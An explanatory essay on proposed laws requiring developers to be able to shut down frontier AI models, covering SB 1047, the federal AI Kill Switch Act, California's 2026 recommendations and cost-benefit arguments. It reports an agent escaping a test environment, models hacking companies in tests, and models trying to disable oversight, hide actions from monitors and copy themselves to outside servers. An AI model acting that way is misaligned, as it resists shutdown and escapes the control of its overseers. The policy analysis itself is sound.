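# Should developers of large AI models be required to be able to shut them down? The arguments, and whether such rules address present harms or future risks

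## What a shutdown requirement is, and how the dispute began

A shutdown requirement is a legal duty on the developer of a large AI model to be able to stop the model promptly, whether it is in training or in use. Some proposals also let a government order the shutdown. California's legislature passed a bill with such a requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Two members of the US Congress introduced a federal version in 2026. As of the start of December 2026, neither California nor Congress had enacted one.

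The proposals cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, bills instead identify these models by the computing power or money spent on training, or by the developer's revenue. Newspapers and politicians usually call a shutdown requirement a "kill switch", a convenient but confusing name.

### How a developer runs a model, and what it can stop

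A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, which do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips and runs the calculations that produce an answer. Engineers call this step inference.

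Most users have no access to a model's weights. The developer keeps copies on servers in its own or a cloud company's data centres, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Because each answer is computed on a machine that the developer runs or rents, the developer can step in at several points. It can suspend one customer's account, switch off a single capability such as web browsing, slow the service down, send all traffic to an earlier version, or stop inference altogether. It can also halt a training run that is still under way. The steps short of a complete stop are graduated measures. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, called a complete stop a "full shutdown", which Lacourt (2024), in *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, explained as ending the training of a covered model, its operation, and the operation of any derivatives under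 the developer's control.

Shutdown is more complicated for agents. An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, giving it the results of its last step and tools to write and run code, send messages or operate other computers. If the developer stops inference, the agent takes no further steps. But a program that the agent has already started on somebody else's machine will keep running, so stopping the model may not end the damage. The developer also doesn't always control everything that needs to be shut down. According to *California moves to wrest the AI stop button from the companies*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, California's expert report of November 2026 treats a shutdown as a set of procedures that the developer works out in advance with its cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and access to the system.

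All of this depends on the developer having the only copies of the weights. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with enough hardware can then download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. The developer can take down its download page or change the licence, but neither step disables copies on other people's servers, because those copies don't need the developer's machines to run and send nothing back to them. Someone who steals unpublished weights is in the same position as someone who downloads published ones.

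Lawmakers have mostly worked within this limit. Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) recounts that SB 1047's sponsor, partly in response to open-source programmers, accepted amendments limiting key duties to models "controlled by the developer". According to Al Bayan, the 2026 California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a missing "power to stop" and weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as separate gaps in the law. That separation seems right, because a duty to be able to stop a model can only bind someone who is still able to stop it, and for open weights the decision that matters is the earlier one to publish them.

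### Capability, authority and trigger

In the autumn of 2026, the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used "kill switch" to mean two different things within about two months, and a person could easily support one and oppose the other. In September, Newsom used the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask for advice on requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an outside body regularly checking that it worked. This kill switch would consist of equipment and procedures inside a company. By late November, his office was using the term for a state power to order an emergency shutdown, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

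A shutdown capability is the developer's technical and organisational ability to stop a model's training or operation promptly. It includes the controls, the staff authorised to use them, contracts with data centres, and drills. A shutdown authority is a government's legal power to order the developer to use that capability. The trigger is the event or finding that the law requires before anyone may give such an order.

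In Kohler's account of its final text, SB 1047 required developers to build and keep the means of a full shutdown, and the state's attorney general enforced the bill by suing for damages, penalties or an injunction. The federal bill covers this capability and also lets the government order a shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the two separately. Its first sentence concerns developers' technical capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut" their models down, and another sentence describes the Secretary of Homeland Security's authority to order a slowdown or shutdown.

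If a company is able to shut down a model but no official can order it to, the decision stays with the company, which may have a great deal of revenue depending on a model it suspects of misbehaving. It is arguably worse if an official can order a shutdown that nobody is able to carry out in time. The trigger matters most to people who worry about abuse of this power, and the proposals use different kinds of trigger. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the federal bill would let the department act after a "covered incident", such as a loss of control (roughly, a model acting against its operator's intentions in a way the operator can't readily stop) or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Under the Californian recommendation, officials could act earlier, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe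 or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Waiting for an incident gives an official less room to invent a pretext, but it may also mean that people die before the official can act.

When Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, presented the federal bill, he warned that powerful systems might "even resist human intervention", according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Whether a model would resist its own shutdown is a research problem about how training has affected its behaviour, and Congress can't settle it by passing a law. The legal duty concerns only whether a person with the right access can cut off the servers, and how fast. A developer could meet that duty even if nobody understands how the model would react to an impending shutdown, provided the model can't access the controls.

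Agents sometimes work on a developer's own infrastructure, and there the research problem makes the legal duty harder to meet. An agent that can change server settings or copy weights to another machine could defeat a switch that works in theory. Al Bayan reported that, under the Californian recommendations, independent technical bodies would periodically test the shutdown procedures, partly to confirm that advanced models can't resist a shutdown or copy their components to other servers.

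### From SB 1047 to the end of 2026

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener defended it by saying that such models "do not exist today but will exist in the near future", as quoted by Lacourt. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support. Both houses passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

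The idea then received less attention. Newsom had asked a group of experts for workable guardrails, but their June 2025 report did not mention a kill switch, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. Later that year he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, a disclosure law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers (Governor of California, 2026). When Lieu presented his own bill in July 2026, he said AI companies still had no legal obligation to maintain a way of shutting their systems down.

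The idea returned in the summer of 2026, and *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the events in order. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its own agents had escaped from a test environment and was responsible. Two days later Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests.

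The Hugging Face break-in probably drew attention to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) but did not prompt it. Nairametrics called the bill a direct response to such incidents, and the timing of its introduction fits that. But the copy on Lieu's website, which already contains the shutdown clause, is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the break-in. Lieu also named Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill.

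In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the old Congress ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but overriding a presidential veto would still take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin listed kill switches among the measures that might attract supermajorities in both parties, though he thought the signs were less clear than for export controls. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have also pushed for action on AI.

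Meanwhile, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave a state agency until 16 November to consult national experts and report on whether a kill switch was feasible and would work, but it imposed no shutdown duty on anyone. Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. As summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would require developers to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters reported that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The recommendations are not binding until the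 legislature acts.

Newsom wanted that to happen within 30 days, before he left office, but the legislative calendar makes this difficult. The new legislature was due to meet on 7 December for an organising session of about two hours, then recess until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. No bill carries over from the previous session. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026), legislative expert Chris Micheli said a special session in December was unlikely. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills from the recommendations, and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could begin preparing before any of the bills became law. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) pointed to a proposal by Senator Josh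 Becker on the pace of AI development and one by Senator Jerry McNerney on safety standards and evaluations. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### The two questions in dispute

People disagree about whether such rules are wise. A 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act. Critics also cite the costs to research and business, and the danger of giving officials such a power at all.

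The other question is whether the rules address existing harms. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the senior member of her party on the House science committee, objected in 2024 that SB 1047 dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". She had in mind present harms such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. According to Kohler, Wiener answered that other bills dealt with many of those. The argument has continued since the bill failed. The November 2026 report also covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. CalMatters observed that the report leaves out discrimination, job loss and the safety of children.

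An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other, though people often argue as if it did. Someone may believe the catastrophic risks are real but not want a governor to be able to switch off a service that millions of people use at work. Others may want a shutdown switch because it is cheap, even though they think those risks are remote.

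## What the proposed laws require

The bills that newspapers call kill-switch laws differ in which companies they cover and whether they apply to training as well as use. Above all, they differ in who decides when a shutdown is needed.

### SB 1047 and the duty to prepare before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

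Computing tends to get cheaper, so 10²⁶ operations would probably have cost less than $100 million at some point, and the law would no longer have covered a model of that size. From 2027 a state agency was to reset the operations threshold every year, but the dollar threshold could change only with inflation. The law would therefore have applied to the most expensive models of the day, regardless of what they could do.

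The bill required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", but did not specify a number of minutes or hours. The developer had to have this ability before it began training, when nobody could yet know whether the model was dangerous. A full shutdown covered training, the model itself and any derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, altered copies and copies built into other software. A copy that someone else had downloaded and was running on their own machines was also a derivative, but the developer did not have to be able to stop it.

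The wording on fine-tuned copies looks like a drafting mistake. The bill counted a copy as a derivative if the extra training used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes copies whose extra training cost $10 million or less, unless another part of the definition covers them. A court might well have read the clause more sensibly, but a company could have used the literal wording to argue that a version of its model was exempt.

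SB 1047 would have let each developer set the conditions under which it would shut a model down. The developer would have had to describe those conditions in detail in a safety and security protocol, and then follow the protocol. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement to the state. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

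Shutting down a model can harm people who depend on it. The bill addressed this in one sentence, which required developers to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a full shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in the state. The sentence didn't specify which services should stay up longest or how much disruption was too much.

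The bill also placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster, such as companies that rent out computing power. It defined a cluster as a set of networked machines able in theory to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

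This clause had no "controlled by a developer" limit, so a cloud company might have needed the ability to stop a modified open-weight model that its original developer could no longer control. But the duty arose only when a customer rented computing power on an enormous scale, far beyond the few chips someone might rent to run a downloaded model.

Under SB 1047, no official could order a shutdown, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which might have had the same effect more slowly. A developer could be fined only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model with training compute that cost $100 million, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. A company that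 never built its shutdown controls, and whose model did no harm, would probably have faced an injunction and legal costs. Cluster operators faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressman Ted Lieu's federal bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to write a rule within 90 days of enactment and revisit it every year. The bill does not itself require companies to build anything. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm. These details come from the text Lieu published, a draft dated ten days before he introduced the bill.

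The $100 million threshold again applies to the market price of the computing used to develop a system, but here the Secretary calculates the price and the definition does not count operations. The company must also offer the technology to others, for instance through a hosted service or a programming interface, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' earnings. A firm that builds its product on another company's model can also qualify, because the definition includes anyone who operates a system that incorporates the technology.

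Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory in its first year of sales could train a model as capable as any on the market without having to meet the bill's requirements. So could a company that kept all its models for internal use. The bill also exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

The Secretary must update these definitions within the same 90 days and then annually, considering factors such as the burden on small businesses, what the technology can do and how its developer releases the weights. The bill doesn't specify how far an update may depart from the original figures. A future Secretary could presumably include a laboratory with little revenue, or exempt a large company in response to its complaints.

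Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to take four actions:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the technology;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

The bill never defines the last item on its list, shutting a model down, and the list doesn't mention training. If the term means more than stopping inference, the obvious additional meaning is ending a training run, but a company could argue otherwise. SB 1047 named training.

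The clause on suspending accounts applies well beyond emergencies. It covers any account that the company or the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or merely of a breach of the law or the company's own terms of service. The company must be *able* to suspend such an account, but the clause does not oblige it to do so because the Secretary has identified one. A loosely written rule could blur this difference.

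The bill sets out graduated measures between normal service and a full shutdown. A company could slow the model's output, limit users' access or computing power, disable one capability, or suspend the system. It could also move an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are meant for cases where there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, and their severity should match the risk. The Secretary must consider whether to require them, and must consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, but does not have to act on either. The binding rule is due after 90 days, while the department has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so companies might have to comply before they see the government's advice.

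### When Washington could give an order

An order under the federal bill requires a finding that a covered incident has already occurred. The Secretary makes the finding after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Evidence that an incident is about to happen isn't enough, however strong it is. A covered incident can take four forms:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one;
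- conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the clause on unintended conduct requires anyone to suffer harm. The Secretary has to wait for an incident, but it doesn't have to be a disaster. A model that hid one action from its monitoring software would qualify.

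The loss-of-control clause is the widest. It covers the pursuit of any unintended goal, with no minimum of harm. Its examples are serious: a model that goes against instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring mechanism or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. They follow the word "including", however, so other conduct could also count. AI systems quite often do something other than what people wanted, so the clause's reach would depend heavily on what officials, and later judges, took a "goal" to be.

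All four forms exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its faults. The exclusion is sensible because testers try to provoke the behaviour on the list, and a company that risked a shutdown order each time they succeeded might test less. But Tom's Hardware pointed out that an event during a test would not appear to trigger the emergency authority, even if an identical event outside a test would. Several of the incidents of 2026 began in tests. Lawyers could argue that an agent that has escaped from a test is no longer in a controlled environment, but the phrase "other structured testing" is not defined.

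A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, so if the Secretary had no other source of information, the emergency order could come two weeks into the emergency. The department could investigate and subpoena documents, but somebody there would first need a reason to do so.

Once the finding is made, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to and including a shutdown. The company must then tell users about the order as far as practicable and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department checks compliance by audit, on-site inspection or some other forensic review, and reports to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report. The company must also preserve the model's weights and activity records, so the shutdown can be reversed.

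A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the petition fails automatically. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't end orders after a fixed period or require the Secretary to lift them when the danger has passed, so an unchallenged order could in theory last indefinitely.

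The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rule and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, but would first have to give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, less than even the lower maximum fine. In setting the fine, the Secretary would weigh the company's good faith and whether it had disclosed the violation voluntarily. A trivial breach or technical defect that the company corrected within 30 days of discovering it wouldn't count as a violation.

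### Kennedy's switch for companies alone

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The companies, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* described the switches as mechanisms to slow down or halt a laboratory's own agents, which suggests that the bill would allow measures short of a complete stop.

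On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked, among other things, whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The cost thresholds in SB 1047 and in Lieu's bill would mostly exclude such software, because a small specialised tool costs far less than $100 million to train. Kennedy's phrase "an advanced AI model" excludes it less clearly. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the question, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

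The day before the failure, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, or Josh Hawley's safety bill.

### The California recommendations

California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would let officials act earlier than Lieu's bill does, but would limit their powers more. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

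The report calls for companies to have what the Governor of California describes as verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can do it. Lieu's federal bill is less strict. It requires a company to "maintain" a shutdown capability but schedules no inspection until after the government has issued an order, so an untested switch might satisfy the bill for years.

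In the September executive order, California suggested that "independent verification organizations" carry out ongoing checks of the switch. The state would certify these outside bodies under a law Newsom signed earlier that month. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for these bodies to apply. Even if the legislature passed a shutdown requirement in January, it could be many months before a certified body inspected a switch.

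Auditors' independence is also a concern. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. The report proposes letting the state revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence. It also suggests considering whether officials should assign the evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their auditors.

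Officials would need the compelling evidence of danger that the report requires before issuing an order. The order would take effect immediately, according to UA.News, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and rescind the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance. Lieu's draft has a similar idea of proportionality, but no equivalent duty to lift the order.

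Accounts of the report differ on when the state could intervene, which a bill would have to settle. CalMatters describes the state's power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. UA.News describes it as depending on evidence of danger and doesn't mention a refusal. Requiring a refusal would always give the company the first chance to act, which would mean fewer wrongful orders. But officials would lose time establishing that the company had refused, and a company could stall by promising to act soon.

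The shutdown clauses are part of a much larger package. The report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. It would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. These powers would let officials intervene during development, before there was a system to shut down.

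### What the law already requires

None of these proposals is law. After SB 1047 failed, California's legislature passed SB 53, which took effect in 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls it a compromise that demands transparency instead of regulatory control. The law requires safety frameworks and incident reports. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, also lists duties to assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, with civil penalties for violations. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protection and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but dropped the requirements to build a shutdown capability and undergo outside audits.

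SB 53 reaches further than Lieu's federal bill in one respect. According to the California Legislature's digest, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a frontier model. Lieu's bill would not apply to a laboratory that sold nothing, even if its staff were using the most capable model in the world.

The incident-reporting requirements are weaker. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53, the bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat was imminent. But CalMatters notes that the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and supporters of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would include the hacking by AI agents in 2026. In his executive order,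 Newsom asked for a definition broad enough to include loss-of-control incidents. Illinois and New York have similar laws to SB 53.

The US government can also take a frontier model offline without a kill-switch law. Tom's Hardware reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and service returned the next day. Lieu's press release said that Commerce had used export law to shut the models down, but the department had ordered a restriction only on foreign nationals, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all users.

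The table compares the proposals with SB 53 as things stood at the start of December 2026.

| | SB 1047 (California) | AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | AI Emergency Button Act (federal) | California recommendations | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models needing over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute; large fine-tuned models; operators of big computing clusters | Companies offering systems that took over $100 million of compute, with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from them | Sellers of advanced AI models, in Kennedy's description | Developers of large AI systems | Large frontier developers |
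| **What must be stoppable** | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls; for clusters, the customer's machines | Inference, user access, particular accounts, and the technology as a whole | The company's own models or agents | Models, under verified protocols | Nothing; the duties concern disclosure and reporting |
| **Who may order a stop** | No official directly; a court could grant an injunction | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody outside the company | State officials | Nobody |
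| **Trigger** | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | A finding that a covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | The company's judgement | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing human control | None |
| **Penalty and appeal** | Up to 10%, then 30%, of compute cost, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat; ordinary court proceedings | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order; petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days | No government order to appeal against | Court challenge, with a possible temporary injunction; the order applies meanwhile | Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting duties |
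| **Status** | Vetoed in September 2024 | In a House committee | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 | Not binding; needs legislation | In force |

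## The case for requiring a shutdown capability early

Supporters of these bills disagree about who should decide to shut a model down, but they agree that the law should require developers to have a shutdown capability before anyone needs it.

Most supporters of a shutdown requirement describe it as a small thing to ask. State Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, basic safety bill" in an interview with Goldman for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). Kennedy called a kill switch "basically an emergency shut-off", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. In August 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote to Governor Newsom that SB 1047 was the "bare minimum". They complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced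 fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers, as Albergotti reported in *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* (2024). Their letter defended the whole bill, though, not just the shutdown clause.

Some supporters want much more. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, welcomed Lieu's bill as a step in the right direction but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

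### Getting ready before the emergency

Supporters of an early requirement argue that a malfunctioning model may do most of its damage within hours, while the controls, contracts and drills that a shutdown capability requires take much longer to set up. If so, a company that begins preparing when the emergency starts will finish too late. Since nobody can reliably predict which model will malfunction, supporters conclude that every large developer should prepare.

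Several groups made versions of this argument in the press release announcing the federal bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the two congressmen for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If a model could do that in ordinary use, an untested switch might fail the first time a company tried it, which is a reason to require drills as well as the switch itself.

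The argument is a form of the precautionary principle, so it doesn't depend on a catastrophe being likely. Under this principle, which governments adopted for environmental policy in the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Without the requirement that measures be cost-effective, the principle could justify almost any restriction.

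Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, used similar reasoning against Anthropic in 2024, when the company was seeking changes to SB 1047. He found it "incongruous" to put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and then argue that companies should only face fines afterwards. Although the threat of a fine can deter carelessness, a fine can't undo such a catastrophe.

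In July 2024 Wiener defended the bill by reassuring investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. A duty to prepare is much weaker if the state can't enforce it until after a disaster. But the final text let the attorney general seek an injunction earlier.

### Why a company that can switch off its servers might need a plan

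Some people who favour AI safety rules think the shutdown clause adds little, because a company can already turn off its own servers. At worst, they say, employees would spend a few hours unplugging them, and that delay would rarely make much difference.

Supporters answer that a few hours could matter a lot when software is doing the damage. An agent that is breaking into other companies' computers can keep attacking new companies for as long as it runs, and the developer's liability grows with the number of victims.

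The better reply is that a written plan settles in advance who decides on a shutdown, on what evidence and how quickly. When a company first has to consider a shutdown, the evidence will probably be unclear. Stopping the model will cost money and anger customers, and the employees on duty may not know whether they have permission. Without a plan, a manager in that position can easily find a reason to delay. A company whose staff have rehearsed a shutdown will also find it harder to tell a government that one is impossible.

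This reply applies better to SB 1047, under which shutdown conditions are written in advance, than to Lieu's bill. A company might have the technical means that Lieu's bill requires but nobody willing to order a shutdown.

Someone also has to notice that a model is misbehaving. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch was "not enough" and called for continuous, automated monitoring of sophisticated models, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). A company could have both a switch and monitoring, and the switch is of little use if the company learns about a problem only from news reports.

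### What the duty costs and what it might save

In a CNBC interview that his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu compared his bill to crash testing for cars and said it would not slow developers down. A shutdown capability is more like a recall, because it deals with faults that appear after release, whereas a crash test finds them before a car goes on sale.

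The low cost also appeals to politicians who oppose a general slowdown. Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both rejected a slowdown in October 2026 but supported a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie said China would not stop if the United States did.

The economic argument works like insurance. The developer spends a modest amount every year, and in return it limits a large loss that may never happen. The duty is worth its cost if

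C < p × s × L

where C is the yearly cost of the shutdown capability, p is the yearly probability of a serious incident, L is the damage the incident would do, and s is the share of that damage the duty would prevent. The share counts only the improvement on what the company would have managed without the law.

Suppose, for illustration, that the equipment, staff and drills cost $5 million a year, which is 1 percent of the revenue at which Lieu's bill starts to cover a company, and that they prevent half the damage.

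| Damage from the incident | Damage prevented | Yearly probability at which the duty breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $500 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 0.1% |

The result depends mainly on the probability of a billion-dollar incident. Reasonable people's estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and there is no long record of such incidents to check them against. On these figures, someone should support the duty if they put the chance at 3 percent a year and oppose it if they put it at 0.1 percent. The $5 million cost is also a guess, but an accountant could improve on it, and doubling it would only double the break-even probability. The share prevented is uncertain too, and it falls towards zero if the model has already copied itself to machines that the developer doesn't control.

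The calculation also shows why a company might not prepare voluntarily. It includes everyone's losses, but a company would consider mainly the part it expected to pay. If a court made it pay a tenth of a $1 billion loss, being prepared would save it only $50 million, and the spending would pay off for the company only if the probability were above 10 percent. Between 1 and 10 percent, the public would gain from the duty but the company would lose money.

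Giving officials the authority to order shutdowns adds a cost, because they will sometimes order one by mistake. One mistaken shutdown every twenty years, at $100 million each, would average $5 million a year. Including this cost would double every probability in the table.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, claims that the requirement would make developers money. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in support of Lieu's bill, and he predicted that companies able to shut down their agents would release products faster and win customers from rivals that couldn't. He may be right about the customers, but if the capability is profitable, companies have a reason to build it without a law. His argument therefore supports having a shutdown capability more than it supports requiring one.

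### Competition and voluntary promises

A company that shuts down its model starts losing revenue immediately, perhaps before it knows whether anything is wrong. Its customers can move to a rival, and if the rival's model has the same fault, the public is hardly any safer. Each company therefore has a reason to wait, even if all of them would accept a rule that bound everyone. Supporters conclude that the law must impose such a rule.

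I find this convincing only for some of the bills.

A law can make every large developer pay for a shutdown capability, so that none of them gains an advantage by spending less on it. But when one company's model misbehaves, only that company has to shut its model down, and it loses customers just as it would have without the law. To change the company's decision about whether to shut down, the law must either hold it to shutdown conditions fixed in advance, as SB 1047 would have, or let someone outside the company order the shutdown. Kennedy's bill, as he describes it, does neither.

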